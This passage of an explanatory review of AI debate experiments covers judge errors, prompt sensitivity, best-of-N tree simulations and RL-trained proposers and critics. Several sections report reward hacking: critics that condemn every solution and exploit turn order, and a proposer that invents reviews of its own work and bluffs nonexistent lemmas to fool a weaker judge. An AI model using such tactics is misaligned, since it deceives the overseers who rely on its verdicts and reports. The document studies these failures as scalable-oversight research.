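The judge then made a table of test cases. In the row for n = 0, it wrote that the program has a special rule for zero and prints 1. The program has no such rule. It sets a variable to 1, doubles it while it is smaller than n, and prints four times the result. The judge could have found the error by following these three short lines of code, but it dismissed the critic's objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

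The critic had found the decisive input and the judge could see the code, but the judge had to do a small calculation and made up the result. This failure is harder to fix than a missing argument, because it isn't obvious that the judge needed better evidence or a more persuasive critic.

Critics also make false claims. In another debate, the larger Qwen critic rejected a correct program after tracing it by hand and skipping a step that updates a counter. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. Such false objections affected 3% to 11% of programs, depending on the pairing, but fewer than 2% of logic puzzles. On both kinds of task, critics more often erred by agreeing with a wrong solution. In most of these cases, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem without questioning it.

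### Rebuttals changed few verdicts

Elasky and colleagues also asked judges for verdicts after the critic's initial assessment but before any speeches. In the successful pairings, the full debate changed the verdict on only one of 120 puzzles for the Gemini judge, seven of 119 for the Opus judge, and 36 of 976 programs for the larger Qwen judge. Macro-F1 did not change significantly. The small Qwen judge changed its verdict more often, on 132 of 988 programs, mostly from rejection to acceptance, but its error rate stayed almost the same.

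A single critique thus helped the judge nearly as much as the full debate did, and used about half as many tokens in the larger Qwen pairing. This agrees with the earlier experiments with assigned sides, in which judges were about as accurate after one round as after several.

The rule against changing position may be part of the reason. The critic in the tree example found the bug only after it had committed to agreeing, and then spent its speeches defending a program it had reason to think was wrong. Letting critics withdraw or revise their assessments might make later rounds more informative. Training, which the team did not test, might also help.

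### How the judge's prompt changed the baseline

The size of the gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended heavily on the judge's prompt. The original prompt included instructions to treat the proposer's defence as biased, trace at least one example, reject a program only if the judge could show a specific failing input, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. The team removed these instructions in a second run and also tried a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters. The transcripts stayed the same throughout.

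| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate scores barely moved, while consultancy scores rose by up to 13 points. Much of the headline 14-point gain therefore came from a weak baseline, and Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pairing. The benefit shrank with the stronger judge, which could classify solutions nearly as well as the critic, and this supports their first condition. They did not rerun the logic puzzles with a simpler prompt, so the gains there could be inflated in the same way.

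The team suspects that the original prompt made the judge so sceptical that it rejected correct programs. The judge did sometimes invent bugs. In one full debate, it overruled two debaters who had correctly accepted a program, citing an error that the preceding line of code prevents. But for consultancy, the paper's error rates do not fit this explanation. Under the original prompt, wrong rejections made up only 3.5% of verdicts, and eliminating all of them would have raised macro-F1 to about 73%, well short of the 77.4% reached with the simpler prompt. The judge must also have accepted fewer incorrect programs under the simpler prompt. A more likely cause is the original instruction to accept a program unless the judge could show a failing input, which a judge without a critic had to find alone.

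The simpler prompt does not help every judge. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 in every format, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable form. Debate still had no measurable advantage with this judge.

### People who changed their minds

Carro's team studied judges who begin with a belief about the question. The team wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with no hidden text and at most 100 words per speech.

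In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The debater with the true statement cites Concorde's commercial service. Its opponent replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," because it has to argue as if reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed.

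Before the debate, the researchers asked each person a more general question, in this case whether people have built supersonic aircraft. They balanced the groups so that about half of the judges answered this question correctly and half incorrectly. They needed both kinds of judges to measure whether debate corrects people who start out wrong and whether it misleads people who start out right.

The five experiments had 507 participants in total. The main debate experiment had 92 judges, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen of the judges who were initially wrong (35%) switched to the right statement, while four of those who were initially right (11%) switched to the wrong one.

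Consultancy had a different effect on its 80 judges. The consultant defended a randomly assigned statement and was no more persuasive when that statement was true. Of the judges who had been wrong, 41% changed their minds, as did 44% of those who had been right. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The samples are small, so the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be chance, and the debate group started ten points lower. Stronger evidence for debate comes from which judges changed their minds. But judges who began with the false general belief were still right only 44% of the time after the debate, up from 20%.

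Combining judges' verdicts also appeared to help. When the researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate with one another made people more confident but no more accurate.

### Model judges who already knew the facts

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models. The table shows judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

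| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise (p = 0.044) and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly misses significance (p = 0.068). Its accuracy fell by a similar amount under consultancy, so the problem may not be specific to debate. The paper's title is too sweeping, since at least one weaker model corrected its judgments through debate.

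The small models had a simpler weakness, a bias toward the argument that came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama showed a similar bias. Averaging accuracy over both orders hides the size of this bias.

One likely reason debate helped people more than the larger models is that these models already knew most of the facts and had few errors left to correct, while people could learn something new from the debate. Khan's model judges had more to gain because they could not have known the hidden story. The capability gap between judge and debaters may also matter, as Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in capability, and the smallest models may be too weak.

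The researchers gave models false beliefs by writing them into the instructions. Average accuracy then started near 50%, as it did for people, but the results were again mixed. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. When that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Unlike a mistaken person, a model told to hold a false belief may still know the truth. It was instructed both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise its view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. When it keeps the false answer, it may be failing to understand the argument or playing the assigned role. A cleaner comparison between people and models would use facts that neither could have known beforehand.

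## Imitating self-play training with a tree of sampled arguments

Elasky and colleagues measured how well a judge's verdicts would serve as rewards, but did not train their proposers on them. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment simulated that step without training a model. For each problem, they sampled many solutions, many critiques of each solution and many rebuttals of each critique. They then calculated how often a proposer would be correct if it favoured the solutions that did best in debate. Adding a critic generally made the proposer more accurate. Replacing typical critiques with the most damaging ones made no detectable difference.

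### Fifty thousand debates about one problem

The debater model first writes 50 solutions to the problem. Then, as the critic, it writes 50 critiques of each solution, and as the proposer it writes 20 rebuttals of each critique. This produces a tree of 50 × 50 × 20 = 50,000 complete debates and takes about 52,500 calls to the model.

Unlike Elasky's critic, this critic is instructed never to concede, so it attacks both correct and incorrect solutions. The proposer is not allowed to concede anything in its rebuttals either.

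A weaker model judges each debate by answering "yes" if it thinks the solution is correct and "no" if it doesn't. The researchers look at the probability that the judge gave to each word and compute

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

They treat this score as the proposer's chance of winning that debate.

### Reweighting from the inside out

At first, every branch of the tree has equal weight. To imitate optimization, the researchers shift weight towards the branches that are better for the player whose turn it is, giving each branch the probability it would have under best-of-n selection.

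Suppose there are N solutions, ranked by score from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. Best-of-n draws n of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest rank. The chance that it picks the solution of rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. The difference is therefore the chance that r is the highest rank drawn. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution's probability rises from 2% to 18%, and the ten best solutions together have a probability of 89%. A solution in the middle of the ranking has a probability of about 0.03%.

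The calculation starts with the last turn of the debate and works back to the first. For each critique, the researchers average the scores of the rebuttals, giving more weight to high scores, and use the result as the critique's value. For each solution, they average the values of the critiques, giving more weight to low values because the critic wins when the proposer loses, and use the result as the solution's value. Finally, they rank the solutions by value and give more weight to those ranked higher. Proposer accuracy is the total weight on correct solutions.

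Each turn has its own sample size, and a size of 1 leaves that turn unoptimized. Since the formula only reweights existing debates, the researchers can optimize the proposer heavily and the critic lightly, or the reverse, without sampling new ones. With RL, each combination would need its own training run.

The 2024 experiments used a cruder form of best-of-N that selected arguments without considering how an opponent would actually answer them. In the tree, a solution's value depends on the critiques written against it. The proposer also writes its own solutions instead of defending an assigned answer, and the researchers measure how many of the selected solutions are right rather than how often the judge is right.

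### Two solutions and three critiques

As an example of the reweighting, suppose the model has written two solutions, A, which is correct, and B, which is wrong. When the judge sees only the solutions, it scores A at 0.60 and B at 0.70. The critic then writes three critiques of each, and there are no rebuttals. Reading one critique at a time, the judge scores A at 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and B at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20, where the 0.20 follows a critique that identifies the error.

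| | No critic | Average critique | Best-of-2 critic | Harshest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Value of B (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Chance that a best-of-10 proposer gives A | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The best-of-2 column uses the formula with the ranking reversed, so the most damaging of the three critiques gets a weight of 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, the next gets 3/9 and the mildest gets 1/9.

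Without a critic, optimization makes the proposer worse. A proposer that chose at random would give the correct solution, A, half the time, while one that selects the best of ten draws almost always gives the incorrect solution, B. The same selection almost always gives A when there is a critic.

A already leads by 0.05 under the average critique. The harshest critique widens the lead to 0.30, but the proposer still chooses A because best-of-n depends only on the order of the solutions. A stronger critic can therefore change proposer accuracy only by changing that order.

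Averaging matters in this example too. If the judge saw one randomly chosen critique of each solution, B, the wrong solution, would score higher in five of the nine possible pairs and A in three, with one tie. Averaging all three critiques of each solution always favours A. An unoptimized critic is therefore more useful in the tree, where each solution's value is an average over all 50 of its critiques, than it would be if the judge saw only one.

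### Programs, puzzles and formal proofs

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The researchers also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12B as judges.

They chose 28 problems from three sources. LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems, and ARC-AGI-1 contains easier versions of the logic puzzles that Elasky's team used. MiniF2F-Lean contains mathematical theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The judge had no proof checker and had to decide from the text whether the proof would pass.

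To leave room for improvement, the researchers kept only problems that Sonnet had solved in one to four of eight attempts (more than 5% and at most 60%). Ten of the 28 problems came from LiveCodeBench.

### A critic corrected the overfitting

When the researchers selected solutions by the judge's score alone, the results depended on the task. On ARC-AGI, accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher with best-of-20 than with an unoptimized proposer. On LiveCodeBench, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell, so the researchers were selecting wrong programs that looked right. There were also signs of judge hacking on the Lean problems.

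Adding an unoptimized critic reduced this problem on both LiveCodeBench and Lean. The judge approved fewer of the selected solutions, but more of them were correct. In the example, solution B likewise loses its high score once it is criticized. The critic may only delay overfitting, because in some cases the accuracy curve began to bend downwards again at the highest levels of proposer optimization.

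A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI. One likely reason is that a critic that is not allowed to concede will sometimes raise false objections to correct solutions. On programming problems, the proposer is instructed to trace its code on any input the critic names and show the actual output, which could expose a false objection.

On Lean, the rebuttal round lowered accuracy and raised the judge's approval more sharply. The proposer apparently got better at defending proofs that did not work. For instance, if the critic says a proof relies on a lemma that does not exist, the proposer is instructed to state the lemma's real name and form. The judge cannot look it up, so a confidently stated but invented lemma may be as convincing as a real one.

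These accuracy gains could come simply from using more computation on each problem. To test this, the researchers generated new solutions with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal together, and selected them without a critic. The extra thinking raised accuracy on all three tasks. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but on Lean, thinking longer before writing the proof helped more than debating it afterwards.

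This control matches the length of a single debate, but the tree uses far more text. Each solution's value depends on 50 critiques, and on up to 1,000 rebuttals when there is a rebuttal round. The comparison therefore shows that debate adds something beyond longer thinking by the proposer, but not that it is the best use of the same total computation.

The main patterns held across several debaters and judges. They also held when the researchers repeated the experiment on 30 problems chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. In this repeat, rebuttals helped even more on ARC-AGI.

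### Selecting harsher critiques changed little

The researchers compared an unoptimized critic with a best-of-10 critic to test whether the critic needs to improve along with the proposer, as it would in self-play. Proposer accuracy was almost the same with either critic on all three tasks, and optimizing the rebuttals made no clear difference either.

On LiveCodeBench, they also varied the optimization of both players together. Without rebuttals, optimizing the critic more had no consistent effect or was slightly harmful. With rebuttals, it seemed to help a little when the proposer was also heavily optimized. To test whether this gain was real, they repeatedly resampled the problems, then the solutions to each problem, then the critiques of each solution, and recalculated the gain each time. The confidence intervals were too wide to distinguish the gain from zero.

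The experiment could miss a modest benefit for several reasons. When the proposer is only lightly optimized, even a perfect critic can help only a little. For example, if 30% of a proposer's solutions are correct and it picks from two, at least one is correct only 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. A lightly optimized critic barely changes the order of the solutions. A heavily optimized critic could change it more, but the estimate then depends on fewer critiques. At best-of-10, ten of the 50 critiques carry 89% of the weight, and at best-of-20, five carry 88%.

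The small number of problems limits the results even more. With only ten programming problems, going from always wrong to always right on one of them raises average accuracy by ten percentage points. The researchers say that their results do not settle whether optimizing the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. They suggest testing harder problems, or optimizing the proposer until it starts to exploit the unoptimized critic, since a stronger critic may help only then. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters at Google DeepMind, later reported that in preliminary runs fixed critics did no better than no critic, so the null result may not carry over to RL.

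### A counterexample with the wrong number

The effect also varied between problems, which the average does not show. A stronger critic improved accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, where it was better at finding an input that makes a wrong program fail, but it lowered accuracy on another problem.

In one of the five, a walker starts at the centre of a tree with N arms, each M vertices long, and moves at random, painting every vertex it reaches. The program must calculate the expected number of steps until the whole tree is painted. The proposer guessed the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1), which gives the right answer of 20 for the one sample it checked, N = 2 and M = 2.

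Two critiques of this program used the example N = 2 and M = 1, for which the formula gives 6. In the weaker critique, the debater also calculated 6, concluded that the formula was right by accident, and insisted that it must fail somewhere else. The judge still gave the program a score of 0.59. In the stronger critique, the debater calculated 4 and declared the formula refuted, and the score fell to zero.

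Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The critique does use an input on which the program fails, but it miscalculates the correct answer, which is 5. The walker reaches one end of this three-vertex path in its first step and then needs four more steps on average to reach the other end. The judge was therefore right to reject the program but did so because of a miscalculation. Selection favours whichever critique lowers the score most, and a similar error could just as easily get a correct program rejected.

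In the problem where optimization did harm, the goal is to buy two kinds of machines as cheaply as possible. The proposer's program searches for the best number of one kind by repeatedly discarding a third of the range. This works only if the cost falls steadily and then rises, and rounding can break that pattern. The strongest critique described this weakness but contained no input that exposed it. It gave two examples, each ending in the conclusion that the program would give the right result, and suggested that a larger case might fail. Choosing the most damaging of several such critiques does not help the judge tell right programs from wrong ones.

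### Averaging critiques or picking the worst

A follow-up comment under the post helps explain the null result. Extra critiques can improve the estimate of a solution's value in two ways. Averaging them gives a more reliable estimate of how well the solution stands up to typical criticism, and searching through them finds the most damaging critique. In the main results, even the unoptimized critic had the full benefit of averaging, so comparing it with an optimized critic measured only the effect of searching.

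The commenter therefore varied the number of critiques, using the same number for averaging and for selecting the worst critique. Averaging had a large effect. Selecting the worst critique added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, where critic optimization had earlier seemed mildly helpful. The comment adds that pooling the judge's scores across critiques beat majority voting by about 20 percentage points, which is surprising because more elaborate ways of pooling answers did no better than majority voting in recent work.

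Averaging can help even when every critique says the solution is wrong. A critic attacking a correct solution has to rely on vague or mistaken objections, while a critic attacking a wrong one sometimes finds the real error. Wrong solutions therefore tend to lose more of their score on average, even if many critiques miss the error.

Picking the critique that gives a solution its lowest score helps when decisive critiques are rare. Suppose that a correct solution always scores 0.60, while a wrong one scores 0.10 after one critique in ten and 0.70 after the others. The wrong solution averages 0.64, so averaging ranks it above the correct one. A best-of-10 critic finds the decisive critique 65% of the time, which lowers the wrong solution's average to about 0.31, below the correct solution's 0.60.

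The same selection backfires if one critique in ten contains a false objection that convinces the judge the correct solution is wrong. An optimized critic is useful only if its most convincing critiques lower the judge's confidence in wrong solutions more than in right ones. This condition is close to the original claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute. Any such difference in these experiments was too small to detect.

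If averaging accounts for most of the benefit, a developer could get it with a fixed reviewer instead of two competing players. Training the proposer by RL against that reviewer would push it towards roughly the same averaged scores, because random variation between critiques tends to cancel out over many updates.

### How well the tree stands in for training

Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-N sampling selects more strongly than a single RL step, although sampling a few dozen solutions per problem uses about as much data as one step and RL training takes many. An RL step changes the model's weights only slightly, while best-of-N keeps only the best output. In its experiments, the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 percentage points, far more than one RL step would achieve. In some settings accuracy fell as the win rate rose, a sign that selection was strong enough to exploit the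 judge.

The fall in accuracy is better evidence than the rise in win rate. Selecting by score raises the average score whenever scores vary, so even a large rise in win rate is weak evidence of what the proposer has learned to do. The procedure does not directly select for wrong solutions, so a fall in accuracy shows that the proposer was under enough pressure to exploit the judge, though not that the critic was under enough pressure to become useful.

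The researchers call success in the tree "necessary but not sufficient" for RL to work with the same protocol and task. It is easy to accept that this is not sufficient, since a model trained with RL can find arguments that appear in no sample and can learn one trick for fooling the judge and use it on every problem. Whether it is necessary is more doubtful, because a critic that is too weak to find errors at the start may learn to find them during training, so a protocol could fail in the tree and still succeed under RL. This should be uncommon if RL mainly sharpens what a model can already do, which is still disputed. The team plans to compare its results with full training runs.

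To save money, the researchers also turned off Sonnet's hidden reasoning, so the critic had to look for errors in text that the judge could read. It often claimed to have found a flaw, realized it was mistaken, and moved on to another. By the time it found a real error, the judge had good reason to distrust it. A critic that could reason privately and present only its best objection might gain more from optimization.

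The one-word judge also differs from realistic training, where the judge would usually reason before deciding. A one-word judge provides the graded scores that best-of-N needs. A reasoning judge would have to give several separate verdicts on each debate, and many solutions would tie. The researchers tried this on LiveCodeBench with eight verdicts per debate, which allows only nine different scores. The judge's reasoning raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little. A critique from the stronger debater helped more than extra reasoning by the weaker judge.

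Longer debates quickly become impractical because each new turn multiplies the size of the tree. Adding one more round with 20 responses per rebuttal would require a million more calls for every problem. A search that explored only the most promising branches would need less computation, but the branches it explored would depend on each player's level of optimization, so the researchers could no longer adjust that level afterwards.

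They also did not test how much their results depend on the wording of the debaters' instructions, and another experiment suggests that the wording of the judge's instructions can matter a great deal. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) applied best-of-16 selection to 1,920 candidate programs from LiveCodeBench, without a critic. Selection alone reproduced the reward hacking that the paper studies in self-play training, which supports using best-of-N as a stand-in for training against a judge. But when the researchers changed one word to make the judge's instructions more lenient, judges from the Llama and Mistral families went from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many, even though the programs and their test results were the same.

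Asking a judge to commit to its own solution before scoring the program reduced this inflation only if the judge could solve the problem. It made the smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, worse. How much overfitting a critic has to correct may therefore depend as much on the judge and its instructions as on the debate protocol.

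## Debaters trained by reinforcement learning on open-ended problems

In 2026, two teams used RL to train a proposer to solve mathematics problems and a critic to attack its solutions. Arnesen and colleagues had assigned their debaters an answer to defend, but here the proposer found its own answer and could win more often by solving more problems correctly. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that the proposer's solutions improved while the judge's verdicts got much worse. In August, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a critic kept the judge's verdicts informative for longer, but they had to limit how much the critic could write.

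### A floor, a ceiling and two debates

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, a language model with public weights, to play both roles. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The problems came from the two hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of math competition problems.

In the shorter of the two debate protocols, the proposer writes a solution, the critic writes one critique, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The longer protocol adds a reply from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. Both protocols are zero-sum games between the proposer and the critic.

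The team compared these protocols with two that had no critic: open consultancy, and RL with verifiable rewards based on the known answers. They expected open consultancy to give a lower bound on the proposer's accuracy and RL with verifiable rewards to give an upper bound.

Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems. The algorithm compared each proposer's reward only with the rewards of other proposers on the same problem, and did the same for critics.

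The team had also tried debates in which each side presents its own solution. The two solutions were often essentially the same, so the debaters either agreed or argued about trivial details. With one solution and a critic, the debaters always have something to argue about.

Accuracy on new problems rose under all four protocols, and both debate protocols ended up with accuracy between that of consultancy and that of the protocol using the known answers. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, the four protocols gave similar results, because it could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly and a critic could help it only a little.

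The plotted results come from a single random seed, although the team's other runs were consistent with them. The researchers also put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, which may explain part of debate's lead. They had not yet compared the trained critic with a static one.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

In the longer debate, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for instance as incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof".

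It had also learned to exploit the order of turns. It agreed in its first critique that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer nothing to rebut. It then declared the solution wrong in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge was harder to mislead, but over time it also rejected correct solutions more often.

Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules. The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, so it gains nothing by admitting that a solution is correct. It also speaks last. The researchers suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would solve the problem or lead to subtler tricks.

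### How a harsh judge can still reward correct answers

The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected so many of its correct solutions. An invented example shows how both can happen. It assumes that 80 of every 100 solutions are correct, and compares the judge before and after the critic learns to make harsh, baseless criticisms.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
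| Wrong solutions accepted | 60% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 43% |
| Extra chance of acceptance for a correct solution | 30 points | 25 points |

At first, the judge accepts 72 of the 80 correct solutions and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so 80 verdicts are right. Later, it accepts only 24 of the correct solutions and rejects 19 of the wrong ones, so 43 verdicts are right. Accepting every solution would be right 80 times, which is better than relying on the judge's later verdicts.

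The proposer, however, learns from differences in reward. Suppose it writes four correct and four wrong solutions to one problem. Before the change, a correct solution earns 0.90, which is 0.15 above the average of 0.75. Afterwards, a correct solution earns 0.30, which is 0.125 above the average of 0.175. The judge's harshness lowers every solution's reward by a similar amount, so the incentive to be correct is nearly as strong as before.

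This works only while the judge still accepts correct solutions noticeably more often than wrong ones. If it accepted 2% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, it would reject all eight solutions in nearly nine groups out of ten, and the proposer would learn nothing from those groups. A developer who cares only about the proposer's answers can therefore tolerate a critic that exploits the judge, but only until the training signal disappears.

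### Gemini with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the rewards. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed, as the judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

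The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school contest. The team trained on half of them and kept the other half for validation. It used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that trained directly on them.

One model played both proposer and critic, with different prompts. Before each turn, it could write reasoning that was hidden from the judge and the opponent. Each player's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. The proposer's solution had no word limit.

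To train on a debate with several turns, the algorithm picks one turn at random. It generates the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. It updates the model only on the chosen turn, so in a two-turn debate about half of each batch trains the proposer and the rest trains the critic. The team also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable. Because of the split batches and the lower learning rate, debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy.

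After training, Kenton and colleagues would use only the proposer's first answer, as in the original proposal. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie. But the proposer and critic share weights, so training also teaches the deployed model to make false accusations. The team has not yet studied how debate training affects deception outside the debate.

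### Measuring judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which describes how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The team treats a falling MCC during training as a sign of reward hacking.

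In the invented example, judge accuracy falls from 80% to 43%, but MCC falls only from 0.33 to 0.23. Rewriting the formula shows why:

MCC = (a − b) · √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))).

Here a and b are the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, p is the share of solutions that are correct, and q is the share the judge accepts. The first factor, a − b, is how much more reward a proposer can expect for a correct solution than for a wrong one. MCC is therefore a better guide than accuracy to whether verdicts are useful as rewards.

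MCC can also change when only the proposer changes. If a judge always accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, its MCC is 0.33 when 80% of solutions are correct but 0.20 when 95% are. This effect is small in the DeepMind experiment, where proposer accuracy rises from 65% to 75%. Over that range, the same judge's MCC would fall only from 0.35 to 0.34.

### A proposer that wrote its own reviews

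Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept increasing. MCC dropped steadily as the judge accepted more wrong answers. The proposer had learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declare that a problem was flawed.

It had also learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's own response shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

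One transcript concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters, numbered in order, at various times during the day. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

The proposer correctly says that any combination of letters 1 to 7 may remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. But it assumes that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. The secretary may have typed letter 9 in the morning, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters are typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible typing orders, and adding these up over all 128 combinations gives 704.

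The proposer answered 128 and then invented reviews of its own solution. One reads "Bob can't find flaws". Bob is the critic's name in the prompts, but this protocol had no critic. The proposer also wrote "Easy win." The judge repeated the argument, wrongly placed letter 9 last instead of first, and accepted the answer. In a debate, the critic could contradict an invented endorsement like this one.

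*More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes similar hacking on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Self-play training without an opponent raised the judge's approval rate from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. When the reward was based on known answers, it was much higher on training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when a judge gave the reward. Using only a fifth of the training problems widened the gap a lot with known answers but only slightly with a judge. One likely reason is that a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool might be enough to teach the model a habit it uses on every problem.

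### Debate raised the peak and kept accuracy there

With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 points over the single-player baseline, 45% of the 4.7-point gap between that baseline and the ceiling, which is training on known answers. This percentage is imprecise because the ceiling comes from only one run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its confidence interval, debate would have closed about two thirds of the gap.

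The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence. They also pooled the debate runs, which used three different word limits and, in one case, a different prompt. Measuring each run at its best point may also slightly favour debate, since a curve that stays near its peak has more chances of a lucky high score.

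The two-point gain is therefore less important than what happened after the peak. A developer who cannot check the answers cannot tell when the baseline has peaked at 72.6%, and further training makes it worse. With debate, training past the peak did little harm within the length of these runs. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate's higher peak has the same cause: while the judge remains hard to fool, the proposer keeps learning mathematics instead of persuasion.

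When the players' rewards levelled off, both could still have been improving, because simultaneous gains can leave the win rate steady. To check this, the researchers tested each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved during roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer during the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently. The researchers also found no clear sign of cycling, in which players keep switching between strategies that beat each other.

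### A real error and an invented one

The trained critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. It also criticized ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, but these criticisms rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

In one debate, the problem reduces to minimizing E·F, where E is the sum of three positive numbers and F is the sum of their reciprocals. The product of the three numbers is 1, and E + F = 8. The proposer calculated that E must be at least about 3.62 and used that value to get an answer of about 15.86.

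The critic, limited to 100 words, objected that E can never equal 3.62. The three numbers are the roots of a cubic equation, and at that value the equation has only one real root. The judge checked this and worked out that the three roots could all be real only if they were equal, which would make E equal to 3. It then tried to find the true minimum and came close, but did not reach the correct value of 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. The critique had given the judge a reason to reject the answer without solving the problem, which is how debate is supposed to help.

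In another debate, the proposer correctly found the values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic wrongly claimed that the proposer had handled the case of a zero first term inconsistently, and called this "the single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions. The judge went through the algebra and accepted the solution.

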